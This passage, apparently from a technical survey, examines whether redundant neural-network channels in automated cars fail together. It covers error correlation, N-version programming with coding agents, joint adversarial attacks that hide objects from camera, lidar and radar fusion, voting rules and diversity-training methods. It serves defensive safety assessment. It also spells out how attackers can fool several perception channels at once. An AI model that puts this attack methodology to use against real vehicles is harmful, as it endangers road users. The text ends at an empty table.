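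Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions from different processes, for which the covariance can be negative. Suppose B was trained mostly on night scenes and has trouble with a different 1% of pictures, such as those of people standing against a low sun. If the two sets of hard pictures don't overlap, the networks never fail together. If half of A's hard pictures are also hard for B, they fail together on 50 pictures in a million.

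Both models describe an average over randomly chosen pairs of versions, as Popov and Strigini (1998) pointed out in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, but a car contains one particular pair. Once training has fixed the weights, a network either misreads a given picture or it doesn't, so θ is 1 or 0. The covariance depends on how much the two networks' sets of misread pictures overlap, and an assessor has to run both networks on the same pictures to measure that.

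### How far the errors of real networks overlap

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured this overlap as a correlation ρ, which is the covariance of the two networks' errors rescaled to run from −1 to 1. If both networks have the same small miss rate p, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \rho p + p^2$$

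Dividing the probability that both networks miss by p gives the share of one network's misses that the other also makes, so for small p the correlation is approximately β.

They trained pairs of small convolutional networks on handwritten letters and on CIFAR-10 photographs. The networks in each pair had the same or different training pictures, architectures and methods for choosing the starting weights. Changing the training pictures had the largest effect on ρ. Changing the architecture or the method for choosing the starting weights moved ρ by about 0.01 at most, but the architectures differed by only one layer. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two, assuming that both networks in a pair are equally accurate.

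| Task | Training pictures | Correlation of errors | Average accuracy | Both networks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Same | 0.71 | 91% | 6.5% |
| Letters | Different | 0.58 | 90% | 6.4% |
| Photographs | Same | 0.74 | 72% | 23% |
| Photographs | Different | 0.65 | 66% | 26% |

Networks trained on different pictures made less similar errors but more of them, so the rate of joint failure hardly changed for letters and rose for photographs. An assessor who gave credit for the lower correlation alone would have done so even though the pair was no safer.

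The networks were especially likely to share the errors they were most confident about. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the pictures into eight equal groups by how certain the two networks were. In the most certain group ρ was 0.99 or 1.0, and in the least certain it was between 0.23 and 0.45. A second network therefore helps least with confident mistakes, which also give a supervising system no warning.

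Correlated errors can help or hurt, depending on how many networks have to be right. In a test with five networks that each read 91% of letters correctly, at least one was right on 96% of letters, at least three on 92%, and all five on 85%. If their errors had been independent, these figures would have been almost 100%, 99% and 62%. The two pedestrian detectors miss the same pedestrian more often than they would if their errors were independent, but they also cause fewer needless stops, because their false detections tend to coincide.

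These correlations come from simple tasks and from networks with high error rates, so they are a poor estimate of β for a commercial detector. A car maker could measure the correlation for its own pair of detectors, but it would need a lot of data to show that the correlation is negligible. If each detector misses once in 1,000 demands, ρ has to be around 0.001 or lower for the pair to have one joint miss in a million. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing this takes about as many test pictures as testing the pair directly, which in this case is millions.

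Any software update can also change the overlap. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, retrained a network that sorts internet traffic into harmless sessions and attacks. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misjudged 784 of the 170,603 test sessions that it had previously judged correctly, so nearly half of its errors were new. A second channel that was right where the old network was wrong might not be right on these sessions.

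### Shared mistakes in separately written programs

Software engineers encountered the same problem long before neural networks became common. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from one specification, and a voter picks the majority answer. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in 1986 by having 27 programmers at two universities each write, without communicating, a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Most of the shared faults involved a few geometric calculations.

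Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI systems in place of the programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the original entry test of 200 cases. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together on 429, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

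Most of the shared failures involved the specification's test of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle covers them. Programs in all three languages and from several tools made this mistake.

Majority voting still helped. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. However, one very poor program accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and voting easily masks a fault that only one program has.

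Voting did much less against the shared fault. The published counts fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. A group of three then fails on those inputs whenever at least two of its members have the fault, which is true of 31% of all possible groups. Averaged over all groups, this would give 131 failures, the figure that Ron and colleagues measured. Voting would have reduced the chance of having this fault only from 38% to 31%.

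Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues studied 224 programming problems and twelve language models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain possible with independent failures. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of programming languages or prompts, so using a different supplier may help more than giving the same supplier the task in a different way.

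Diversity still helps on ordinary inputs despite shared errors. *Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports clear evidence of some benefit but no agreement on its size. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude from the 1986 experiment and a large programming contest that adding a second, different program makes failure ten to a hundred times rarer on average. That corresponds to a β of 10% to 1%, which overlaps with the range of the IEC checklist.

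### When an attacker chooses the input

The covariance formula remains correct under attack, but P(x) is now the distribution of inputs the attacker chooses. An attacker who finds one picture that defeats both networks can use it every time, which makes the probability of joint failure 1. That picture might never occur in ordinary driving, in which case it adds nothing to p_A, p_B or the covariance measured there. Even accurate measurements on ordinary pictures therefore set no upper limit on the probability of joint failure under attack.

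The relevant quantity is the joint attack success, J. If a tester starts with 1,000 pictures that both detectors read correctly, and for 300 of them finds an alteration within the budget ε that defeats both detectors, J is 30% for that attack. Because another attack may do better, this value is a lower bound on what an attacker with the same budget and knowledge could achieve.

T does not give this number. Each of the two linear models in the worked example has a score of 1.5 and misses the pedestrian if that score falls to zero or below. Suppose their weights now agree on 500 of the 1,000 inputs and disagree on the other 500, so their gradients are perpendicular. The earlier attack, which changes every input by 0.02 against the first model, still lowers that model's score by 20. In the second model, 500 of the changes lower the score and 500 raise it, so the score does not change and T is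 zero.

An attacker who suspects that there are two models can choose to change only the 500 inputs on which their weights agree. Both scores then fall by 500 × 0.02 = 10, and both models miss the pedestrian. J is now 100% for the same pair, picture and budget. The smallest change that fools both models is just over 0.003 per input, twice what it takes to fool one.

If the two models' weights had opposite signs on all 1,000 inputs, no change could lower both scores. But one model's score would always be the negative of the other's, so the two could never detect the same pedestrian. Two detectors that do the same job well must agree to some extent, and an attacker can look for changes that exploit that agreement.

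Against real networks, the attacker follows the gradient of the two networks' summed losses, or at each step attacks whichever network still gives the right answer. An attacker without the weights can do this with a surrogate for each channel. Testers who build attacks on one detector and try them on the other don't search for inputs that fool both, so they can measure a low T even when J is high, as with the linear and quadratic models of Tramèr and colleagues.

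J can't exceed the success rate of the best possible attack on the most resistant channel, because a joint attack has to defeat every channel. This limit holds regardless of how similar or different the channels are. For example, if no attack within the budget succeeds against one of the detectors on more than 20% of pictures, J is at most 20%, even if the other detector always fails. Proving a figure like 20% is difficult because the best attack is usually unknown.

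In computer security, designers can make some joint attacks impossible. In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues run several variants of a program on the same inputs and watch for differences in behaviour. They build the variants so that, for certain kinds of attack, no single input can exploit all of them. For instance, two copies can use separate ranges of memory addresses, so an attack that relies on a fixed address works in only one. This is possible because engineers know exactly what such an attack requires, whereas nobody has a comparable description covering every adversarial image.

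### Kinds of attack and the attacker's effort

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies the covariance formula to two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for attacks. Here x is an attack and θ(x) is the chance that a detector misses it. Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability remains useful against deliberate attackers because the defender doesn't know what the attackers will do. For a one-off attack by a hostile government, they accept that extrapolating from past statistics is close to impossible, so a probability has to express strength of belief.

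They also warn that attackers control the mix of attacks, so a detector's average success rate is a weak guide. They recommend measuring the rate separately for each kind of attack. For any one kind, the chance that both detectors fail can't exceed the failure rate of the better detector.

Suppose, with invented figures for the car, that stickers defeat detector A 80% of the time and detector B 5%, while faint noise defeats A 10% of the time and B 60%. Both detectors then fail together on at most 5% of sticker attacks and 10% of noise attacks, so the joint failure rate is at most 10% for any mix of the two. This limit holds only for attacks like those in the test. It does not cover an attacker who uses stickers and noise in the same attack or designs better stickers.

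Complementary detectors like these are an example of what Littlewood and Strigini call tailored diversity, in which designers choose each defence to be strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. Buying from separate suppliers only keeps one supplier's mistakes out of the other's detector. To get tailored diversity, a car maker would first find out which attacks defeat its main detector and then look for a second detector that resists them.

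Littlewood and Strigini also consider how much work redundancy adds for an attacker. Breaking into all N servers takes about N times the work of breaking into one if their passwords are different and well chosen, but very little extra work if they all share a hidden flaw. If one compromised server can corrupt the rest, redundancy gives the attacker more places to start.

*Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) treats the attacker's effort as the counterpart of time to failure in reliability engineering. Its example is a motor controller with three encrypted channels and two-out-of-three voting. An attacker has to break two channels to forge a command but only one to read confidential data, so adding channels can improve safety while weakening secrecy.

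Giving the channels different keys makes forging considerably harder. Suppose an attacker tries keys one at a time, first for one channel and then for another. With one shared key, trying a tenth of the possible keys gives a 10% chance of success. With separate keys, the same number of attempts gives a 0.5% chance of finding the two keys a forger needs. Gashi and colleagues caution that different keys won't make up for a serious weakness in the encryption itself.

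Attacking two neural networks is more like exploiting a flaw that two servers share than guessing a different password for each. An attacker with a surrogate for each network can search for a joint attack in one run by computing two gradients per step instead of one. The main difficulty is that fooling both networks usually requires a larger or more conspicuous change to the scene, such as the doubled change per input in the linear example. The most useful measure of effort for the car is therefore the budget at which J becomes high. Computing time matters less because an attacker can reuse a pattern once it is found.

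### What the voter does with wrong answers

If two pedestrian detectors miss the same person, both report no one there, and the car drives on with no sign of trouble. Two sign classifiers can both be wrong and still disagree, because a sign has many possible wrong labels. If one reads a stop sign as a speed limit and the other reads it as a yield sign, the car can detect the error from their disagreement and slow down or alert the driver. Bloomfield and colleagues make the general point that the value of diversity depends on whether failures are identical as well as on whether they are simultaneous.

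| Arrangement | To cause a dangerous failure, an attacker must | To force a needless stop, an attacker must |
|---|---|---|
| Two pedestrian detectors, one vote brakes | make both miss the person | make either detect a phantom |
| Three pedestrian detectors, two votes brake | make any two miss the person | make any two detect a phantom |
| Two sign classifiers, disagreement triggers the safe state | make both report the same wrong sign | make either report a wrong sign |
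| Three sign classifiers, lack of a majority triggers the safe state | make two report the same wrong sign | make two report different wrong signs |

If a car stops whenever its two sign classifiers disagree, it is harder for an attacker to make the car act on a wrong sign, but fooling either classifier is enough to stop it. Repeated stops on a motorway are dangerous. For this arrangement, J should count only the attempts in which both classifiers report the same wrong sign, and testers should count the forced stops separately.

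How often fooled classifiers agree on a wrong answer depends on the networks and the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a deep network and a linear model, which usually chose the same wrong digit when both were fooled. The attacks of Liu and colleagues rarely made another network give the attacker's chosen wrong answer unless they were built using several surrogate networks.

A voter can also remove the benefit of disagreement between channels. Bloomfield and colleagues worked with a self-driving golf cart that measures distance with a laser scanner and a stereo camera. Two channels that disagree can't produce a majority, so the cart trusted the scanner and used the camera as a check. If a voter always follows the trusted channel, an attacker only has to fool that channel.

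Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, tested several voting rules under attack. They trained three convolutional networks of different designs, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, on the same photographs of German traffic signs. The attack changed each pixel by up to 3% of the brightness range in ten small steps. It reduced the accuracy of majority voting from 97.89% to 61.74%, and that of the best single network, VGG16, from 97.34% to 56.77%.

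Gao and colleagues do not state which network they built the altered pictures against, which affects how to interpret the comparison. One clue is another of their rules, a weighted vote that gave EfficientNetB0 57% of the total weight. Because EfficientNetB0 always outvoted the other two networks, the weighted vote should have had exactly the same accuracy as EfficientNetB0 alone. It did on unaltered pictures, at 98.16%. Under attack, however, the weighted vote scored 60.74% and EfficientNetB0 alone scored 55.47%, which is impossible if the pictures and weights were the same.

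Most likely, they tested each single network on pictures built against that network and tested the votes on another set, probably the one built against AlexNet, whose accuracy of 46.90% is the same in both comparisons. If so, EfficientNetB0 by itself got 60.74% of that set right, and majority voting gained one percentage point over it, compared with the five-point gain over VGG16 in the published figures.

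Majority voting also made more of the most dangerous errors, such as reading a limit of 30 as 80. On the altered pictures, it made 338 of these errors and the weighted vote made 62. A third rule, which combines the networks' confidence scores and gives more weight to the safer networks, made 48. When all three networks disagreed, the majority voter used the answer from AlexNet, which was the least accurate of the three and probably the one under direct attack. Slowing down in those cases would have turned some wrong answers into needless stops, but Gao and colleagues do not report how many there were.

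They also did not test images built to fool all three networks at once. An attacker who knew about the vote could target any two networks, or EfficientNetB0 alone under the weighted rule, and would probably push accuracy below 61.74%.

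## Channels that use different sensors

The redundant networks compared so far mostly take the same kind of data as input. A car maker can instead give each channel its own kind of sensor. Under the IEC checklist, sensors that rely on different physical principles earn more points than sensors of different makes. Automated cars commonly combine cameras, lidar and radar. A camera records the colour and brightness of light. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a cloud of points at known distances. A radar does much the same with radio waves. It works in fog and rain and measures speed as well as distance, but it resolves direction and shape only coarsely.

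Safety calculations often start by treating such channels as independent. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road. In one example, a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. Combining the estimated miss rates, treating them as independent, gives about 11 failures to brake per million encounters. This calculation needs about a hundredth of the data that a test of the whole system would need.

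Werling and colleagues assume independence in this first analysis because the sensors work differently, and their framework includes a later step for examining dependence. The figures are illustrative, but the result depends heavily on this assumption. The sensors miss about two pedestrians in 1,000 on average, so a β of only 2% would add about 40 shared failures per million to the 11 calculated under independence.

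Different sensors can share causes of failure even without an attacker. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) models two kinds of sensor in an example with invented data. Blocked views and small objects degrade one, while dense traffic and long distances degrade the other. Dense traffic also blocks views, so it degrades both sensors, but a standard fault tree treats the four conditions as independent. When the model includes this link, the system's failure rate becomes about 30% more sensitive to blocked views.

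### One object behind every measurement

Many attacks fail when channels use different sensors. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, point out that stickers and paint change an object's colours but not its shape, so they barely affect a lidar. Laser pulses can mislead a lidar, but at the time nobody had shown that they also fool the networks that read camera images. An attacker could combine the two methods but would have to synchronise them precisely.

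The explanation of transfer from aligned gradients also seems not to apply here. Two camera networks can respond alike to the same pixel, but a camera network and a lidar network take different inputs, brightness values and points. However, both inputs depend on the shape of the same physical object. Both networks' losses therefore have a gradient with respect to that shape, and an attacker can look for shape changes that mislead both. This search is more constrained than editing pixels, because one solid surface has to produce both measurements.

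### A traffic cone that camera and lidar both miss

Cao and colleagues carried out this kind of attack. They assumed the attacker knows the car's perception software completely, perhaps from renting the same model of car and reverse engineering it, and can record the target road beforehand. The attacker leaves a slightly misshapen object in the lane and wants the car to drive into it. The objects were a traffic cone one metre tall, a bench and a toy car large enough for a child to sit in.

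The targets were perception networks from two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware.AI. Each system has one network for the camera and another for the lidar, and combines their results with fixed rules, so each sensor with its network is a channel. Cao and colleagues tested four pairings of two lidar networks with two camera networks, using 100 recorded road scenes for each object. They counted an attack as successful only if both networks missed the object, so their success rate is J for a car that brakes when either channel detects something.

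The cone and the bench succeeded in all 100 scenes against every pairing they were tried on, and the toy car in 91 to 97. No point on the surface moved more than 2 cm along any axis. With a limit of 1 cm the cone still succeeded in 93% of scenes, and with 0.5 cm in 76%. Random dents of about the same average size fooled both networks in 8%. As with the linear models earlier, resistance to random disturbances is little evidence of resistance to aimed ones.

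An attacker without the exact software would have to rely on transfer. Toy cars built against one pairing of networks fooled the other pairings about 75% of the time on average. This probably overstates transfer between unrelated systems, because each pairing shares a network with two of the three others.

The physical evidence is more limited. Cao and colleagues drove a real vehicle around an altered 75 cm printed cube, but they tested only a lidar with an older network because they lost access to the vehicle before they could test the camera. The network detected an ordinary box in 84 of 99 frames and the altered cube in one of 108. They then tested both sensors in a laboratory on a model road at roughly one-seventh scale. Both networks missed an altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, but the system detected a normal cone at 19 of the 20.

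Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that they never tested the complete attack on a real car and that they attacked only systems that combine the channels by fixed rules. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) later tested systems that combine the channels with a neural network. Their version of the 2021 attack hid a traffic cone from one system, DeepInteraction, at 73% of the placements where the cone had been detectable, but from another, BEVFusion, at only 3%. Their task was harder because one object had to work at every placement, which may explain part of the difference from the 2021 results.

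The 3% figure is weak evidence that BEVFusion is safe. Cui and colleagues' own attack, which changes the cone's colours as well as its shape, succeeded at 81% of placements against BEVFusion and 100% against DeepInteraction. That attack assumes full knowledge of the target. All the tests were digital, and Cui and colleagues leave real objects and sensors to future work.

### When one sensor outweighs the others

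The camera and lidar networks in Apollo are separate channels, at least if the rules let either one stop the car. Many newer systems instead merge partly processed data from all the sensors inside one network, which produces a single output. Such a system has several sensors but only one channel, so the checklist's credit for diverse sensors does not apply to it.

Cui and colleagues measured how much each sensor matters by giving a system altered data from one sensor and unaltered data from the other. The table shows each system's average detection confidence for the cone. They counted the cone as detected when the confidence was 0.3 or more.

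| Altered data | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Camera only | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Lidar only | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.02 |

DeepInteraction practically stops detecting the cone when the camera data change, even though the lidar data still show a normal cone. BEVFusion depends more on the lidar. Two cars with the same sensors can therefore have opposite weak points. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) reports attacks through the camera alone on five systems that merge camera and lidar data. On average, the attacks lowered mean average precision, a measure of detection quality that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.82 to 0.35.

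Adding a sensor can make a detector easier to fool. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated an object on a vehicle's roof designed to hide the whole vehicle from a following car. The same object had to work on every vehicle in the dataset. In data from North American cities, it hid 43% of the vehicles that a merged camera and lidar detector found without the object. A comparable attack on a lidar-only detector hid 24%. On KITTI, a smaller public dataset, the figures were almost the same, at 33% and 32%.

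The attack worked mainly through the camera data. When Tu and colleagues optimised the object against only the lidar part of the merged detector, it hid 10% of vehicles in the city data. When they optimised it against only the camera part, it hid 43%, the same share as when they attacked both parts.

Based on these numbers, it may be better to keep the lidar detector as a separate channel that can brake the car on its own. J for missed vehicles would then be at most 24% if no stronger attack on the lidar detector exists, compared with 43% for the merged detector, but the car would brake needlessly more often.

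Systems that merge camera and radar data have a similar problem. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five such systems, altering the data from one sensor at a time. The camera attacks were mostly kinds of blur, which require no knowledge of the network, yet they did severe damage even at moderate strength. Altering the radar data did much less damage, particularly in object detection. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the networks' dependence on detailed camera data and to the filtering of sparse radar readings. The resistance to radar attacks is therefore not reassuring, because a network whose output barely changes when its radar data are wrong probably gets little help from correct radar data when the camera fails.

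### From missed detections to collisions

A missed detection matters only if it changes what the car does. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, found that every earlier study of object-hiding attacks had measured success on the detector and not on the whole driving system. *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports early tests of two well-known camera attacks in a complete driving loop, at speeds common on roads with stop signs. Neither attack changed the car's behaviour.

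Few studies have tested whole vehicles with several sensors. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 121 papers and found that researchers had tested only four of 59 attacks on detection or localisation against a system that combines sensors. In another paper titled *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception and reached a similar conclusion. The layer that combines the sensors is the least examined target, although the car's redundancy depends on it.

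Zhang and colleagues note that object tracking tolerates occasional misses, so it helps against a hidden obstacle much as sign memory helps against a hidden sign. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers 35 metres in about four seconds, or about 40 frames at ten frames a second. If its detectors caught the altered cone in 10% of frames, they would detect it about four times, and the outcome would depend on how many detections the tracker requires before the car brakes.

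Cao and colleagues tested their adversarial cone in simulation. Apollo drove into it in all 100 runs at 30 km/h, and neither network detected it in any frame. With a normal cone, the car stopped every time. This is good evidence that a joint attack can still work after tracking and planning, but only in a simulator, where sensor data are cleaner than in reality, and when the attacker knows the software.

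In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) attacked a system that combines camera, lidar and radar, using a single type of object that affects all three. In tests on a real vehicle, two small objects kept a target vehicle continuously hidden from the perception system. This weakens the hope that adding radar to camera and lidar is enough to prevent such attacks. The tests don't establish how often the attack would carry over to other cars' software, and attacks on commercial sign readers rarely carried over.

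An attacker can also aim for the opposite error. Khan and colleagues simulated a combined infrared and lidar attack that creates a phantom obstacle in both sensors, which would stop even a car that brakes only when two sensors agree.

### Pairing a learned detector with a simple rule

All these attacks targeted neural networks that interpret the sensor data. The altered cone is still a metre tall and reflects laser light. The lidar measures its distance correctly, but the network fails to recognise the resulting points as an obstacle. A rule that brakes when enough points stand above the road in the car's path might well have stopped the car.

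The second channel could therefore be a simple rule with no learned part, preferably on a sensor that the first channel does not use. For the car with pedestrian detectors, the rule could be to brake if the radar receives an echo above a certain strength from within the car's path, at a distance shorter than the car needs to stop. The rule can apply the brakes whatever the camera network reports. The table compares the two channels.

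| Situation | Camera network | Radar distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Printed pattern on a wall near a pedestrian | May miss the pedestrian | Still receives the pedestrian's echo |
| Pedestrian hidden behind a parked van | No view | Weak echo or none |
| Obstacle that reflects radio waves poorly | May detect it | May miss it |
| Hostile radio signals | Unaffected | May miss real objects or report phantoms |

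The main benefit, in the first row, is that changing colours does not affect the radar echo, so the attacker has to interfere with the radar as well. Zhang and colleagues report that using a transmitter to hide an object from a radar means saturating the receiver with strong signals, and that the attacker's distance from the car limits the effect. Special reflecting tags can also create or remove radar detections without a transmitter. The rule is harder to fool with a roadside poster, but a determined attacker can still defeat it.

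The two channels can share weaknesses through the rest of the car. The radar rule must pick out the echoes that come from the car's path. If it gets the lane from the camera network, fooling that network can also make the rule check the wrong area. If the software discards radar warnings that the camera doesn't confirm, fooling the camera network can defeat both channels. Both channels also need the same brakes.

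Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system with a limiter that caps the steering force without using perception. The limiter reliably prevents a violent swerve, but the car can still drift out of its lane within the limit, and the driver has to correct that. They argue that relying on the driver in this way fails in cars that let the driver look away. A distance threshold similarly doesn't cover whatever falls below it.

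Emergency braking in ordinary cars, which often uses radar, already works somewhat like the proposed rule. But Cao and colleagues cite a test in which the systems in popular car models failed to avoid crashes 60% of the time.

The simplest rule also loses a lot of performance as speed rises. Suppose the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, and the radar can distinguish directions only to within 4 degrees.

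| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Width of the radar beam at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m | 0.6 m |
| 60 km/h | 28 m | 2.0 m |
| 100 km/h | 69 m | 4.8 m |

A motorway lane is about 3.6 metres wide. At 30 km/h the rule can distinguish a person in the lane from a post beside it. At 100 km/h a single beam is wider than the lane, so a parked car on the hard shoulder could trigger the brakes. Bridges and metal plates in the road also return strong echoes. Engineers can reduce needless braking by ignoring echoes from stationary objects, but then the rule would ignore a pedestrian who is standing still.

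A car maker can limit the rule to low speeds or buy a radar with a finer beam. It can also add software that recognises what the echoes come from. The best such software uses neural networks, as Cao and colleagues note. It would recover much of the lost performance, but the second channel would again be learned.

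## Training networks so that they do not share weaknesses

If both of the car's channels have to be learned, a designer can try to train them so that no single input defeats both. Researchers have tested this idea mostly on small image classifiers, combining two to ten networks into an *ensemble* that averages their scores into one answer. Unlike a pair of redundant channels, an ensemble can be wrong when one member is right. But for a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a pedestrian, the average is always wrong when every member is wrong. The ensemble's error rate under the strongest attack is therefore an upper limit on J for channels that can each brake alone.

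Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs in ten categories, and ResNet-20, a small convolutional network.

### Different second choices

A classifier gives each category a probability. For a photograph of a dog, every member of an ensemble should give "dog" the highest probability, but one member might divide the rest between cat and horse and another between truck and ship. An attack that pushes one member towards its second choice is then less likely to push the others to the same wrong answer. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, turned this idea into a training method called adaptive diversity promoting (ADP). For each training picture it minimises

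$$\sum_k \ell_k \;-\; a\,H(\bar p) \;-\; b\,\log D$$

where ℓ_k is the ordinary loss of member k, and a and b are weights that the designer sets. H is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which grows as they spread more evenly over the categories. D measures how much the members differ. To compute it, one takes each member's probabilities for the wrong categories, treats them as a vector of length one, and squares the volume that these vectors span. D is 1 if the vectors are perpendicular and 0 if two of them are identical. The entropy term is necessary because without it, training would push the probability of the right category to 1 and leave nothing to distribute among the others.

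Pang and colleagues trained three ResNet-20 networks this way and attacked them with full access to their weights. A standard gradient attack that changed each pixel by up to 1% of the brightness range (about 2.5 levels out of 255) left the ensemble with 48.4% accuracy, compared with 23.4% after ordinary training. Doubling the limit reduced these figures to 30.4% and 6.6%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the gain at the 1% limit was smaller, from 11.7% to 18.3%.

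The ensemble's error on ordinary CIFAR-10 images even fell slightly, from 6.8% to 6.6%. But each member alone got worse, and the members' average error rose from 8.5% to 9.5%. Averaging their predictions hides this loss of accuracy, but a car maker who used the members as separate channels would have a higher error rate in each channel.

### Misaligned gradients

Attacks transfer when two networks' loss gradients point in similar directions. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalised this alignment directly. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) is the second term in

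$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell_i \;+\; \lambda \log \sum_{i<j} e^{\cos\theta_{ij}}$$

where N is the number of members and θ_ij is the angle between the gradients of members i and j. The most closely aligned pair contributes most to the sum, so training mainly pushes that pair apart.

Kariyappa and Qureshi trained five ResNet-20 networks not to share weaknesses, and tested them only against attackers who knew the architecture and the training pictures but not the weights. When attackers could change each pixel value by up to about 8 levels, the most effective of five attack methods left the ensemble with 50.0% accuracy, compared with 8.6% after ordinary training. At 23 levels, accuracy rose only from 3.2% to 11.7%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 88.9% to 84.0%. An ensemble of mixed architectures lost only 1.5 points on ordinary pictures, and its accuracy at 8 levels rose from 10.6% to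 42.4%.

With two networks, the penalty is lowest when the gradients point in opposite directions. In the extreme case, this produces the pair of linear models that can never detect the same pedestrian. With more networks, there is little to gain from the penalty, because the most spread-out arrangement of N gradients has a cosine of −1/(N − 1) between each pair, which is −0.5 for three networks and −0.25 for five. Adam and Speciel (2020) point out in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* that, as N grows, this arrangement approaches the perpendicular gradients expected from networks trained separately without the penalty.

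### Separated vulnerabilities

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, worked with the fragile features that networks learn from their data. Their method first exposes the weak points of each member and then trains the other members to resist them. Take a photograph of a dog, $x_s$, with its label $y_s$, and a photograph of a car, $x$. For member j, the method searches for

$$x'_j = \arg\min_z \|f_j(z) - f_j(x)\|^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

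where f_j is the output of one of the member's inner layers. The result still looks like the dog to a person, but member j responds to it as it would to the car. Each other member i then learns to label such pictures "dog" by minimising

$$\sum_{j \ne i} \ell_i(x'_j, y_s)$$

In adversarial training, a network learns to resist attacks on itself, which forces it to give up fragile features. Under DVERGE, a network can keep fragile features as long as the other networks in the ensemble do not rely on the same ones. This helps to preserve accuracy on unperturbed inputs, which stayed close to that of an ensemble with ordinary training.

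The method greatly reduced transfer. In an ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks, with a perturbation budget of about 8 levels, only 3% to 6% of the examples that fooled one member also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% under ADP. Under GAL, two of the three members shared more than 80% of their adversarial examples, which suggests that the gradient penalty had not separated them.

Yang and colleagues describe this ensemble's accuracy under direct attack as still quite low, although better than that of the earlier methods. They expected the low accuracy, because DVERGE distributes the vulnerabilities among the members without removing them. An assessor who looked only at T would miss this and give the ensemble a large credit.

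### Perpendicular gradients and smooth losses

A gradient describes a network's loss only close to one picture. Two networks can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still have class borders that lie close together. The analysis in *TRS* (2021) makes this precise for two networks. Suppose that no loss gradient is longer than B, and that κ limits how fast the gradients change from one picture to the next. The chance that a targeted attack fools both networks is then at most

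$$\frac{\xi_1 + \xi_2}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \kappa\,\varepsilon^2}$$

as long as the denominator is positive. Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the networks' average losses on ordinary pictures, ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either network assigns to the attacker's chosen label before the attack, and S is the highest cosine between their gradients at any picture.

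The formula shows how little alignment alone can achieve. When S falls from 1 to 0, meaning that identical gradients become perpendicular, the expression in brackets falls only from 2 to 1.71. Halving the length of the gradients halves the whole middle term. The training objective therefore penalises both properties for each pair of members:

$$\lambda_a\,|\cos\theta| \;+\; \lambda_b \max_{\hat x}\big(\|g_1(\hat x)\| + \|g_2(\hat x)\|\big)$$

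The search for the largest gradients g₁ and g₂ covers every picture x̂ within a small distance of the training picture, so the losses have to be smooth throughout that neighbourhood. Taking the absolute value of the similarity between the two networks' gradients makes training push them towards being perpendicular instead of opposite.

*TRS* reports a negligible loss of ordinary accuracy and compares the methods under direct attack on CIFAR-10. The table gives the ensembles' accuracy.

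| Training method | One-step attack, 5 levels | 50-step attack, 2.5 levels | 50-step attack, 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
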